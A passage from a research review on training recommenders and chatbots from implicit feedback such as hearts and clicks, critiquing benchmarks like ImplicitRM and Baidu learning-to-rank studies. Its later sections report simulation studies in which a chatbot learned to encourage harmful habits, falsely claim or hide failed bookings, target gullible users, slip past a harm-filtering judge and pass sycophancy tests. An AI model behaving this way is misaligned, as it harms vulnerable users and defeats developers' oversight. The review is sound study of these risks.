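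The examples are simple, with rewards chosen to make each objective fail, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Experiments in which language models learn manipulation from simulated users are a more direct test. Still, the objectives fail even though Carroll and colleagues assume that the developer knows every reward function and how it changes, which strengthens the argument because a developer with only a log of positive reactions knows far less. Keeping a random group of users on an older system would help measure how much a new one changes people, but wouldn't settle which changes are legitimate.

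### Users who steer the system

People also change their behaviour on purpose to shape their feeds. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users through an online labour market, and nearly 60% said they actively curated their feeds. Some watched videos to the end because the videos belonged to the right category, even when they didn't find them interesting. Others avoided topics they liked, such as hiking or religion, to keep them out of the feed. These are self-reports from paid respondents, so the share among all users may differ.

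Haupt and colleagues model this as a game. The platform first fixes a rule for turning viewing records into recommendations. During a trial period, it shows users a mixture of content and they choose what to watch. It then recommends one type of content to each user. A naive platform assumes that the trial choices simply reflect users' preferences, although users know the rule and take it into account when choosing.

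In their example, the majority likes all majority content and most mainstream content. A smaller group likes minority content and mainstream content equally, say 90% of each, and dislikes majority content. Everyone cares twice as much about later recommendations as about the trial. The platform recommends minority content to users who watched any of it or watched nothing, and majority content to the rest.

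The minority's best response is to watch no mainstream content. They would get some enjoyment now from watching a mainstream video, but they would risk looking like part of the majority. The log therefore shows a reaction rate of zero for videos that these users like 90% of the time. A developer who interpreted the missing reactions as dislike would conclude that these users hate mainstream content.

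Haupt and colleagues also conclude that minority users watch minority videos they dislike to signal who they are. The survey answers fit this, but the worked example doesn't quite support it, because a user who skips everything else gets minority content under the platform's rule anyway.

Strategic viewing can hurt the people who do it. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, each member of a group would be at least as well off if the others in the group watched sincerely. When members exaggerate their tastes, the platform learns an exaggerated picture of the group and may fail to recognize members with ordinary tastes. In the example, showing everyone mainstream content would please both groups 90% of the time and remove any reason to pretend.

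A platform that anticipates strategic behaviour can do at least as well as a naive one. To do so, it needs to know what users truly like, and the log of a naive platform doesn't contain that. Haupt and colleagues therefore suggest three measures that need less knowledge:

- The platform can act as if minorities were larger than they appear in the data, so that their members have less need to exaggerate.
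- It can promise not to learn from content that nearly everyone likes. Users must believe the promise, and the platform must know which content qualifies.
- It can choose trial content that users are likely to enjoy and that still distinguishes between groups, which again requires some idea of their tastes.

They also recommend explicit signals such as likes, because users can press a button without giving up anything they want to watch. But users still have a motive to steer the feed with their likes. One respondent reported liking animal videos and comedy that they didn't enjoy, to move the feed away from darker content. A chatbot user who wants shorter replies could likewise withhold a heart from a long reply she enjoyed.

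## Offline tests against known preferences

An offline test checks a trained model against preferences that researchers know from a source other than the log, without showing the model's outputs to new users. In some tests, researchers start with rated answers and hide most of the ratings by a rule they choose, leaving only some of the positive ones. They train the model on those and compare its scores with the hidden ratings. This can show that a method recovers preferences when reactions go missing according to that rule.

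In other tests, researchers train the model on a real log and compare its predictions with separate evidence, such as ratings of randomly chosen items or the judgements of paid experts. Reactions are missing from these logs for whatever reasons real users had for not reacting. But each result applies to only one product, and the separate evidence may not measure what that product's users like.

### ImplicitRM on three rated datasets

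Wang and colleagues hid the labels in three public datasets to test ImplicitRM, their method for learning preference and reaction rate together. NVIDIA's HelpSteer contains about 37,000 answers with helpfulness scores. UltraFeedback has answers to about 64,000 prompts, scored by GPT-4. PKU-SafeRLHF has more than 30,000 dialogues with labels for how harmful they are. They split each dataset's scores at the median into liked and disliked. The "known preferences" are therefore annotators' ratings, GPT-4's scores and harm labels. None of them comes from the person who asked the question, and few users would copy an answer because it was harmless.

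The main measure is R², which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the true labels. A perfect model gets 1, and a model that always predicts the average label gets 0. The table shows the naive method (which treats every missing reaction as negative), the strongest of the 14 other competing methods, and two reduced versions of ImplicitRM.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
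|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Non-negative positive-unlabelled loss | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| SelectMix | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| LaGAM | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM, no silent output counted as liked | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM, reaction-rate network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM has the highest R² on all three datasets. It beats the second-best method by 0.03 to 0.05, a much smaller lead than it has over the naive method. The second-best method is Kiryo and colleagues' non-negative loss on HelpSteer, SelectMix (a method for learning from partly wrong labels) on UltraFeedback, and LaGAM (a newer positive-unlabelled method) on PKU-SafeRLHF.

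ImplicitRM had the lowest root mean squared error on all three datasets, but other methods had a lower mean absolute error (the average size of a model's mistakes) on two of them. Four methods beat it on HelpSteer, where SelectMix had the lowest error, at 0.262 against ImplicitRM's 0.292. Two beat it on UltraFeedback, where SelectMix was again the best, at 0.168 against 0.196. ImplicitRM therefore seems to make fewer large mistakes but more small ones. The tables give no margins of error, so the narrow leads are hard to judge.

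The default language model had already been trained as a reward model, but the gains don't depend on that training. With the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B, R² on PKU-SafeRLHF rose from 0.479 for the naive method to 0.755 for ImplicitRM. With the larger Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.613 to 0.806.

In one of the reduced versions, Wang and colleagues removed the possibility that a user liked an output and stayed silent, then rescaled the remaining shares. Every silent output then counts as a full negative for preference, just as in the naive method. The reaction-rate network can't affect the result, because it no longer changes the preference labels. As described, this version has the same training objective as the naive method, yet its R² on UltraFeedback is 0.446 and the naive method's is 0.146.

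Something other than the objective must differ between the two runs, perhaps the learning rate or when training stopped. On these figures, that difference accounts for 56% to 80% of ImplicitRM's gain over the naive method, depending on the dataset, so the naive scores are a poor baseline for judging what the new objective adds.

### Simulated users who react at one rate

According to the main text, the simulation gives each output a chance of a reaction that depends on its true preference, Y*, which is 1 for a liked output and 0 for a disliked one. The appendix gives the chance that a user acts as 0.5^(1 − Y*), which is 1 for every liked output and 0.5 for every disliked one. The 0.5 has no effect, because the simulated log never records a reaction to a disliked output. Wang and colleagues then hide randomly chosen positives until only a share α of the liked outputs has a reaction.

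This makes t(x) = α for every output, so neither the prompt nor the answer affects how readily a simulated user reacts. The logs therefore lack the varying rates that Wang and colleagues built ImplicitRM to handle.

With a constant reaction rate, the naive method should rank outputs correctly, but its scores will be too low, which reduces R². Suppose everyone likes half the outputs, nobody likes the rest, and users react to half of what they like. A naive model with unlimited data would give 0.5 to every liked output and 0 to every disliked one. It would rank them perfectly but get an R² of 0.5. If users reacted to a tenth of what they liked, the ranking would still be perfect, but R² would be −0.62.

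A method can therefore raise R² without learning anything new about which outputs users prefer. When both ImplicitRM networks start at the same values, ImplicitRM's scores in the simple setting of the earlier section approach the square root of the reaction share. In the example with α = 0.5, taking the square root raises the liked outputs' score from 0.5 to 0.71 and R² from 0.5 to 0.83, but leaves the order of the outputs unchanged. Wang and colleagues report only measures of error in the scores, so it isn't clear how much of ImplicitRM's lead comes from ranking outputs better and how much from setting the overall level of the scores more accurately.

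The constant rate also undermines two of their explanations. They say positive-unlabelled methods did worse because selection bias violates an assumption of uniformity, but hiding liked outputs at random satisfies the constant-rate assumption these methods need. They also froze the reaction-rate network, saw R² fall, and concluded that reaction rates differ between outputs. The simulation gives all liked outputs the same rate, so the drop shows only that an untrained guess at the rate makes the results worse. Replacing the network with a single trained number would have been a better comparison, since this simulation needs only one.

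Wang and colleagues also varied α from 0.1 to 0.9. Every method improved as α rose, and ImplicitRM had the highest R² throughout. On UltraFeedback, its lead over the naive method shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10. We would expect this if much of the lead came from the overall level of its scores, since the naive scores are nearly right when users react to nearly everything they like. Even at α = 0.1, one in 20 outputs would get a reaction if users liked half of them, which is about 50 times the rate of hearts at Meta.

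To test methods on the problem ImplicitRM was designed for, the simulated rate would have to vary with something in the model's input. HelpSteer would suit this, because its annotators also rated how wordy and complex each answer was. Simulated users could copy short answers much more often than long ones, regardless of helpfulness. Only a method that separates r from t should then stop favouring short answers.

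### Training chatbots on the recovered rewards

Wang and colleagues next used some of the reward models to train two small language models on PKU-SafeRLHF with an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model being trained writes four answers, and GRPO reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 20 training steps, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether the answers to harmful requests were safe. The table shows the share of safe answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

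| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Best rival | 90.6% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

ImplicitRM also came first on all three benchmarks with the other model, Qwen3-4B, where it scored 98.2%, 98.7% and 89.7%.

This is in one respect better evidence than the R² scores, because a reward model can't do better here just by getting the overall level of its scores right. Standard GRPO subtracts the group average from each score and divides the result by the spread of scores in that group, so multiplying every score by the same positive constant changes nothing. If the margins are reliable, ImplicitRM probably gave a better signal about which answers to the same prompt were safer.

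The benchmarks measure only part of what a chatbot should do. Under the judge's instructions, any firm refusal of a harmful request counts as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would score 100%. The published comparison also omits the two models' scores before training, so it doesn't show whether training with the naive reward model made them safer or less safe.

### Varying rates that the method already knows

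Saito and colleagues ran a simulation in which exposure rates varied. They fitted one model to 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens website to get a "true" preference for every user and film, and another to which films people had rated to get a "true" chance of exposure. They raised the exposure chances to a power between 0.5 and 4, where higher powers made exposure more uneven, then multiplied them by the preferences to get the probabilities for drawing artificial clicks.

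Dividing by exposure beat the naive method at every setting. When exposure was least uneven, it came close to a model trained on the true preferences. When exposure was most uneven, its advantage over the naive method was small because of the noise that Saito and colleagues' variance formula predicts.

But their method received the exact exposure probabilities used to generate the clicks. ImplicitRM had to estimate reaction rates, but the simulation kept them constant. Neither experiment tests whether a method can estimate rates that vary, which a developer with a chatbot log has to do.

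### Songs and videos chosen at random

In a few real recommender datasets, some of the items that users saw or rated were chosen at random. Yahoo! R3 contains ratings by 15,400 users of 1,000 songs. Most come from ordinary use of a music service, but *Invariant debiasing learning for recommendation via biased imputation* (2024) counts about 54,000 ratings of songs picked at random. Coat is much smaller, with 290 users, 6,960 ratings of coats they selected themselves and 4,640 of coats chosen at random (*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, 2024). KuaiRand comes from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, which inserted random videos into its normal feed millions of times (*ConAlign*, 2026).

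Researchers train the model on the ordinary part of the log, where the old recommender chose the items, and test it on the part where items were chosen at random. Good test results therefore can't come from copying the old recommender's choices.

Saito and colleagues' test on Yahoo! R3 counted ratings of four or five as positive reactions and treated lower ratings as missing. On *recall*, the share of a user's liked songs that reach the top five, their method scored 9.6% higher than an earlier one that also models exposure. It scored 20.4% higher on a measure that gives more credit when liked songs rank higher. The method also did well on the less popular half of the songs, except when the test counted only the top recommendation. Saito and colleagues suspect that their popularity-based estimate of exposure caused this exception. Correction has often helped in later tests too. *Debiased Recommendation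 with Noisy Feedback* found that most correction methods beat the naive one on Coat and two other datasets, one of music and one of video.

However, a reanalysis by Wang, Shi and colleagues, *Debias Can Be Unreliable* (2024), questioned how these tests measure success. They point out that the usual recall metric is computed by ranking only the few randomly chosen items that a user rated. Suppose a user rated ten random songs out of 1,000. On average, reaching the top five of those ten is about as hard as reaching the top 500 of the whole catalogue. But a music service that recommends five songs needs those five to be the best of all 1,000.

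Their correction ranks the whole catalogue, finds the score needed to reach the top five, and counts how many of the liked random songs score higher. They checked it on KuaiRec, a video dataset that they treat as containing each user's response to every item, so they could also compute the true recall.

| Method | KuaiRec, usual recall | KuaiRec, true recall | Yahoo! R3, usual recall | Yahoo! R3, corrected recall |
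|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.6% | 2.57% | 70.9% | 1.31% |
| Division by exposure | 48.9% | 2.66% | 65.7% | 0.95% |
| Division plus filled-in ratings | 48.5% | 2.62% | 72.0% | 0.75% |
| AutoDebias | 51.8% | 3.17% | 80.9% | 5.50% |
| DNS | 52.9% | 2.37% | 83.3% | 4.90% |

On KuaiRec, DNS has the best recall as usually measured but the worst true recall. On Yahoo! R3, a correction that divides by exposure and fills in missing ratings looks slightly better than no correction, but it finds little more than half as many liked songs when ranking the whole catalogue. AutoDebias finds about four times as many as the uncorrected model, so some corrections can help. The reanalysis shows that a published gain on a handful of random items may not carry over to the top of the list, and this may also apply to Saito and colleagues' recall.

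Some methods also train on part of the random data. *Invariant debiasing learning* gives these methods 5% of the random data as labels and uses another 5% to choose settings. Their results show what a company could gain from a small randomised experiment, so they don't measure what it could learn from its ordinary log alone.

These datasets have a further limit for chatbots. Random selection addresses exposure, but the Yahoo! R3 test creates its positive reactions from ratings. A user who rates a song five always counts as having reacted, so the test can't include people who love a song but don't react. KuaiRand records real behaviour instead of ratings, so its random part measures engagement. *When Category Means Move* (2026), an audit based on KuaiRand, warns that its own rankings can favour content that maximises engagement. The chat equivalent of a random test would be to compare a reward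 model trained on copied responses with a survey of randomly chosen users.

### Clicks and expert labels at Baidu

The largest public test of this kind uses a log of over 1.2 billion web search sessions from April 2022, released by Baidu, the Chinese search company. Experts rated 397,572 query-document pairs from 0 to 4. Baidu's researchers had found that four standard corrections for position did no better overall than training on raw clicks. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) noticed that a random ordering would have beaten every model in that comparison, so they repeated it more carefully in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*.

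They removed placeholder documents, trained their own language model to represent queries and documents, and tuned each method separately. For their main comparison, they trained on about 1.8 million sessions. To check that there was a bias to correct, they estimated in four ways how much less attention lower positions get. The estimates were similar, and all showed a strong effect.

The table reports click error and ranking quality. Click error measures how badly a model predicts clicks in new sessions, so lower is better. Ranking quality is the sum of the expert ratings of the top ten documents, with more weight on documents ranked higher.

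| Method | Click error | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |
| Raw clicks | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| RegressionEM | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Division by exposure | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Raw clicks, trained on order within the list | – | 8.23 |
| BM25 | – | 9.54 |

All three corrections predicted clicks better than the raw-click model. On the experts' ratings, two beat it by less than 2%, and the third, division by exposure, was significantly worse. Changing the loss helped much more. Training a model to order the results within each list, still on raw clicks, raised quality by 9%.

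RegressionEM is almost the same method as ImplicitRM, applied to search. It divides each missing reaction between "relevant but unseen" and "irrelevant" with the same formula, apart from ImplicitRM's smoothing. Its reaction rate depends only on position, so the rate is far easier to learn than ImplicitRM's. Even so, its gains on the experts' ratings were small and only sometimes statistically significant.

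BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, ranked documents better than every model trained on clicks. Hager and colleagues gave some of these models BM25 scores as an input, and after training on clicks they still ranked documents worse than BM25 alone.

Training whole language models with the corrections, instead of small networks on top of a fixed one, produced larger but inconsistent differences. The two-tower correction raised ranking quality from 7.25 to 7.46, while dividing by exposure lowered it to 6.30. The best model used no correction and scored 8.48.

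The corrections may still have recovered what users wanted. The experts rated documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates for a query, whereas users had clicked only among the top ten. Nearly everything in a top ten probably matches the query's words already, so a model may learn little from clicks about word matching, which is the basis of BM25's rankings. Also, only 12.7% of the experts' queries appeared in the training data.

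Experts and users may also disagree. Someone who searches for the name of her bank probably wants the login page, but an expert might give the top rating to an article about the bank. Hager and colleagues list this as one of several possible explanations, along with more complicated user behaviour and a search engine that was already good. They can't tell which is right. Their study does show that a model that predicts clicks better doesn't necessarily agree better with a separate judge, so a developer can't choose between reward models just by how well they predict the log.

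### Later work on search logs

In *CLAX*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) tried richer models of how people search, including some that assume users read down the list and may stop once they are satisfied. The software could train on the full Baidu log in under two hours, but they compared the models with expert ratings on a subset of about 2.4 million sessions. Models that predicted clicks better still didn't reliably rank documents better. However, the models that assume users read down the list ranked documents about as well as the strong list-based losses in the 2024 study, and a mixture of three simpler models beat each of the three at both click prediction and ranking. More realistic assumptions about behaviour may therefore help where correcting for position alone didn't.

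*RewardRank* (2025) trains a model to predict whether a user will click on anything in a list, and reports a ranking quality of 8.42 against the experts' labels. This is the highest score among the click-trained methods it compares, slightly above the 8.23 in the table, but well below BM25's.

Studies of the same log can also differ in which sessions they include. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) trained only on sessions with a click among the first ten results. In Hager and colleagues' sample, over half of all sessions had no click anywhere. Dropping sessions without clicks removes much of the evidence about how often people react, so a result from one of these samples may not hold in the other.

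*Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) examines another possible explanation, that the search engine was already too good. It takes a search dataset with expert labels, simulates clicks on lists ordered by rankers of varying quality, and trains two-tower models on each log. The models rank best when the logged order was random. The paper also cites reports that such models perform steadily worse as the live system improves. One explanation is that a good ranker rarely moves a document to another position, which removes the overlap that Chen and colleagues showed is necessary. Another is that position and relevance become hard to tell apart when the best documents are always at the top. In either case, a company that uses one log to improve its system may find the next log less informative.

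## Simulated users in a repeated training loop

To study the whole feedback loop with real people, researchers would have to repeatedly release a system, collect reactions and retrain it, and they would still need to find out separately what people liked. In a simulation, researchers decide what each user likes, so they can check every round against those known preferences. They can also test different systems on the same users, and a system that learns to give dangerous advice harms no one. The drawback is that simulated users react only in the ways they were programmed to.

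### Recommenders retrained on users' choices

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users choosing among items such as songs or videos. Each user had fixed tastes over 20 attributes. Her tastes and an item's attributes determined the item's *utility*, its value to her on a scale from 0 to 1. In every round, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item she hadn't picked before.

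The simulated users knew 98% of an item's utility on average before choosing, but they favoured items near the top of the list. They multiplied the apparent utility of the item in position n by n^−0.8, which is about 0.16 in tenth place. A user would therefore pick an item with an apparent utility of 0.1 at the top of the list over one with 0.5 in tenth place. The log recorded only these picks.

Four recommenders learned from this log. One ranked items by popularity, one matched item attributes to each user's past picks, and one used the picks of the user's friends. The fourth used *matrix factorization*, which describes each user and item by a few learned numbers and recommends items whose numbers fit the user's. For comparison, Chaney and colleagues added a random recommender and an ideal one that ranked items by true utility.

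They tried two training schedules. Under one, the recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, and then served users for 50 more. Under the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90 rounds on all the picks so far.

To measure how alike users became, Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the one the recommender ranked as most similar. They divided the number of items both users picked by the number at least one picked, so two users with ten picks each and five in common would score 5/15. They then subtracted the same pair's score under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should overlap.

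When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference faded. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. The users' tastes were fixed, so the growing similarity came entirely from what the recommenders showed them.

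The evidence for the title's claim of decreased utility is weaker. Users who did worse relative to the ideal platform generally also had more in common with their nearest neighbour. But this is a correlation, and unusual tastes could explain both, since a recommender that misjudges someone may keep offering her what the majority picks. In a preliminary trial, reweighting the log to correct for the recommender's influence raised utility and reduced similarity, as the theory of exposure predicts.

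### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs

A simulated chatbot user has to react to text, which a simple formula can't do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore used language models to simulate the users. The chatbot in their main experiments was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training that Meta released in 2024, so the results come from a model that is now several generations old.

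They built four environments, each a type of conversation in which they expected trouble.

| Environment | Simulated situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence and wants approval | Encourage the behaviour |
| Booking-assistance | A user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Claim success, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of booking |
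| Action-advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, making the user more likely to try it |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals a political stance | Agree strongly, however extreme the stance |

Another language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice. Each conversation contained one or two replies from the chatbot being trained.

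In three environments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. In action-advice, GPT-4o-mini did this instead because Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations got a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth got a thumbs down. The other seven eighths got no label and weren't used in training. Williams and colleagues used these cutoffs because the models playing the user were bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally.

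The chatbot then trained on the labelled conversations with KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a method designed for answers labelled good or bad one at a time. KTO makes good answers more probable and bad answers less probable than under a reference model. It measures each change against the chatbot's average drift from that model, so changes that affect good and bad answers alike have no benefit. After each update, the chatbot held new conversations and trained on the new thumbs ratings, until the ratings stopped rising.

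Before training, almost all of the chatbot's replies were harmless, except for some in action-advice. It already tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to avoid notice. In another, a chatbot whose booking attempt had failed asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

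Three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. Some behaviour spread beyond the situations used in training. For example, the chatbot trained on action-advice consistently lied about bookings.

In their theory of influenceable preferences, described earlier, Carroll and colleagues warned that a short horizon does not prevent influence that works quickly. The therapy-talk results support this. Each conversation ended after a single reply, so the chatbot couldn't have been sacrificing one rating to earn a better one later. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was unstable at that length, so the comparison is weak evidence about longer horizons.

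### Targeting a small minority

In those runs, every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit. This is implausible for therapy-talk, since many people would rate honest advice above encouragement to keep gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into "gameable" users, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and others who didn't. The chatbot could see notes that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

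When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In a blog post of the same title, Williams and colleagues add that the rate of harm among gameable users hardly depended on their share of the population. They suggest that learning depends on the number of examples, much as a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than a twentieth of its training data. Even if the chatbot harmed every gameable user, only 2% of randomly sampled conversations would contain harm, so a developer who looked at the average would see very little of it.

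Since "gullible" is a strong hint, Williams and colleagues also tested weaker ones in populations where half the users were gameable. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned to target users even faster. Another version had no notes, and the opening messages were hard to tell apart. The chatbot had difficulty targeting users in one-turn conversations but not in two-turn ones. When the opening messages were identical, so only the later conversation could reveal the type of user, the chatbot behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

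These weaker hints might not be enough in a population with few gameable users. Suppose harmful encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by as much as it lowers anyone else's. It then raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If half of all users are gameable, any hint in that direction is enough. If 2% are, the hint has to be at least 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. An explicit note can be that much more common among them, but a turn of phrase may not be. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the 75% and 20% would probably change with the share of gameable users.

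### Safety data, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety data into every round of training. They used PKU-SafeRLHF and a similar dataset from Anthropic, treating the better answer in each pair as a positive example and the worse one as a negative. This reduced harm only slightly, even when up to 75% of the training data came from such datasets.

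They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They varied its instructions, tried a five-point harm scale, and in one version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. No version was clearly best. Filtering often reduced harm, but it failed in two ways.

In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge missed subtler behaviour. It could see that the booking tool had failed, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often let through. Users would eventually discover a false confirmation, but they might never suspect that the chatbot had discouraged them because its tool was broken.

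In therapy-talk and political-questions, the chatbot became harmful even though the judge caught most of the harmful conversations. By the end, the judge was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. Williams and colleagues think that slightly permissive replies got past the judge and earned better ratings than cautious ones, and that the chatbot extended this pattern to replies far worse than any that had passed. If they are right, a developer who removed every harmful example would still have to make sure that the ratings didn't consistently favour the more permissive of the harmless replies.

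Standard safety tests barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues used two tests of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One checks whether a chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests another, and the other whether it praises an essay or poem more when the user claims to like it. A third test measures how often a model completes sentences in a toxic way. Even when all users were gameable during training, the scores often stayed the same. With 2% gameable users in therapy-talk, they matched the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harm in therapy-talk, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

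The test questions did not indicate that the user was gameable. In the discussion below the blog post, the researchers guess that adding descriptions of such users to the questions would make the scores much worse. A developer can check a chatbot's replies to the kinds of user in its training conversations, but outsiders usually don't have those conversations. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning was also a poor check, because the chatbot nearly always presented the harmful advice there as good for the user.

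### What applies to positive-only logs

Simulated users could give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the ratings directly determined which they gave. A conversation rated highly enough always got a thumbs up, so every highly satisfied user reacted. The training data excluded conversations with no thumb, so the chatbot never learned from them. The study therefore examines reactions that a system can lead people to give, and can't show how to interpret a missing reaction when the reason for it is unclear.

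The main conclusion should still hold for positive-only logs, because the harm doesn't depend on negative labels. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues trained the chatbot only to imitate the conversations with the highest ratings. The results were similar, although training was slower and less reliable. A system trained to earn hearts could also learn to get them by harmful means.

A small group could have even more influence on a positive-only log, because the log includes only users who react. Suppose 98% of users give a heart to one message in a thousand, and the other 2% give one to a message in twenty. The 2% would supply about half of all the hearts. If these users also welcomed flattery or encouragement of bad habits, much of what a reward model learned about good answers would come from them.

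The simulation doesn't show whether training on hearts would raise preference r or only the reaction rate t, or whether corrections for missing reactions would help or hurt. A new experiment could give each simulated user a hidden rating of every reply and a separate chance of pressing the heart, which might be higher after an affectionate goodbye. Researchers would train a reward model on the hearts alone, train the chatbot on the reward model's scores, collect new hearts and repeat. The hidden ratings would show whether users liked the new replies better.

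Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the good answers in one dataset and gave the rest more weight, and KTO still matched or beat DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of answers. This tolerance for unbalanced data doesn't settle the question either, because they removed the discarded answers completely. In a log that records only hearts, answers that users liked but didn't heart remain, and a developer who counts silence as dislike would label them bad.

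Ethayarajh and colleagues also show that an example has little effect on training once the chatbot's probability for it is far enough above or below the reference model's. This may limit the damage from false labels that contradict what the chatbot has already learned, but it may also keep difficult but correct examples from affecting training. Neither result shows how well KTO would work if most of the answers labeled "bad" were actually good.

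Neither simulation allows users' tastes to change. Chaney and colleagues fixed every user's tastes, and Williams and colleagues started each conversation with a new situation, so no user carried a changed preference into the next round. Simulating lasting changes in r(x) would require users who return and remember earlier rounds.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

One objection to the chatbot study is that the researchers designed its users to reward harm. The booking tool always fails, and in action-advice, users who take the harmful step have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings. Williams and colleagues themselves call the action-advice setup unrealistic. In the other three environments, Llama served as both the untrained chatbot and the user, so the chatbot may have learned replies that Llama rates more highly than people would. In action-advice, the chatbot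 learned to exploit ratings from a different model, GPT-4o-mini, which partly answers this last concern.

Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. For that, a small minority of real people who give exploitable feedback would be enough. They give several reasons to expect such a minority. Some people prefer replies that confirm their views, some react before the harm becomes apparent, and some may deliberately reward bad behaviour. People also can't see everything a chatbot does, so almost anyone, gullible or not, would thank it for a booking that appeared to have gone through.

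This is a good defence of the claim that such harm is possible, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. A minority of real users would have to react often enough to influence training, and the chatbot would have to be able to recognise them. Williams and colleagues also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm involved companies known to train on user feedback, including Chai. That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the training caused those replies.

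Williams and colleagues didn't test real users because repeated releases would be expensive and, in situations like these, possibly unethical. Instead they cite work from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which included a study with people and showed that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead the annotators who judge their answers to factual and programming questions. Williams and colleagues expect users to be easier to exploit than annotators, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it. Wen and colleagues' result makes deception of real people more credible, but they didn't test whether a chatbot would single out vulnerable people.

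A later study, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also used simulated users but measured the effect with general tests of honesty. The researchers created 20,000 conversations between a chatbot and a mixture of benign and biased users, then trained the chatbot on the conversations and the users' feedback. When 10% of the users were biased, the chatbot became significantly less honest. One of the paper's main tests compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, so it could detect dishonesty that the tests of sycophancy and toxicity might miss.

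This supports the idea that a minority's feedback can affect a chatbot's behaviour more widely, although small differences on such tests are hard to interpret. In another experiment in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, the researchers mixed bad medical advice into ordinary training data. One model's deception rate didn't rise consistently with the share of bad advice. It was 25.7% with none, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%.

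*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites all three studies as evidence that training on feedback, bad examples or conversations with biased users can lead to manipulation or wider dishonesty. None of the three trained a chatbot on the reactions of its ordinary users. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 comes closer, but OpenAI's account of it lacks the controlled comparison that makes a simulation informative.

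## Studies of what users' reactions and silences mean

When a user doesn't press the heart, other evidence can help explain why. Companies can check whether the user sent another message, how far they scrolled through the answer, and whether they came back later, as Meta did with users who gave hearts. Researchers can also ask users what they wanted. Each kind of evidence helps only if it is easier to interpret than the missing heart.

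### What users type next

In chat, the most obvious evidence of a user's reaction is their next message. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had the language model gpt-oss-120b sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. It makes sense that negative messages outnumber positive ones, because users may get a better answer by complaining but gain nothing more by saying thank you.

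Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, used labels that GPT-4 had assigned to 88,920 WildChat conversations. About 12% contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction.

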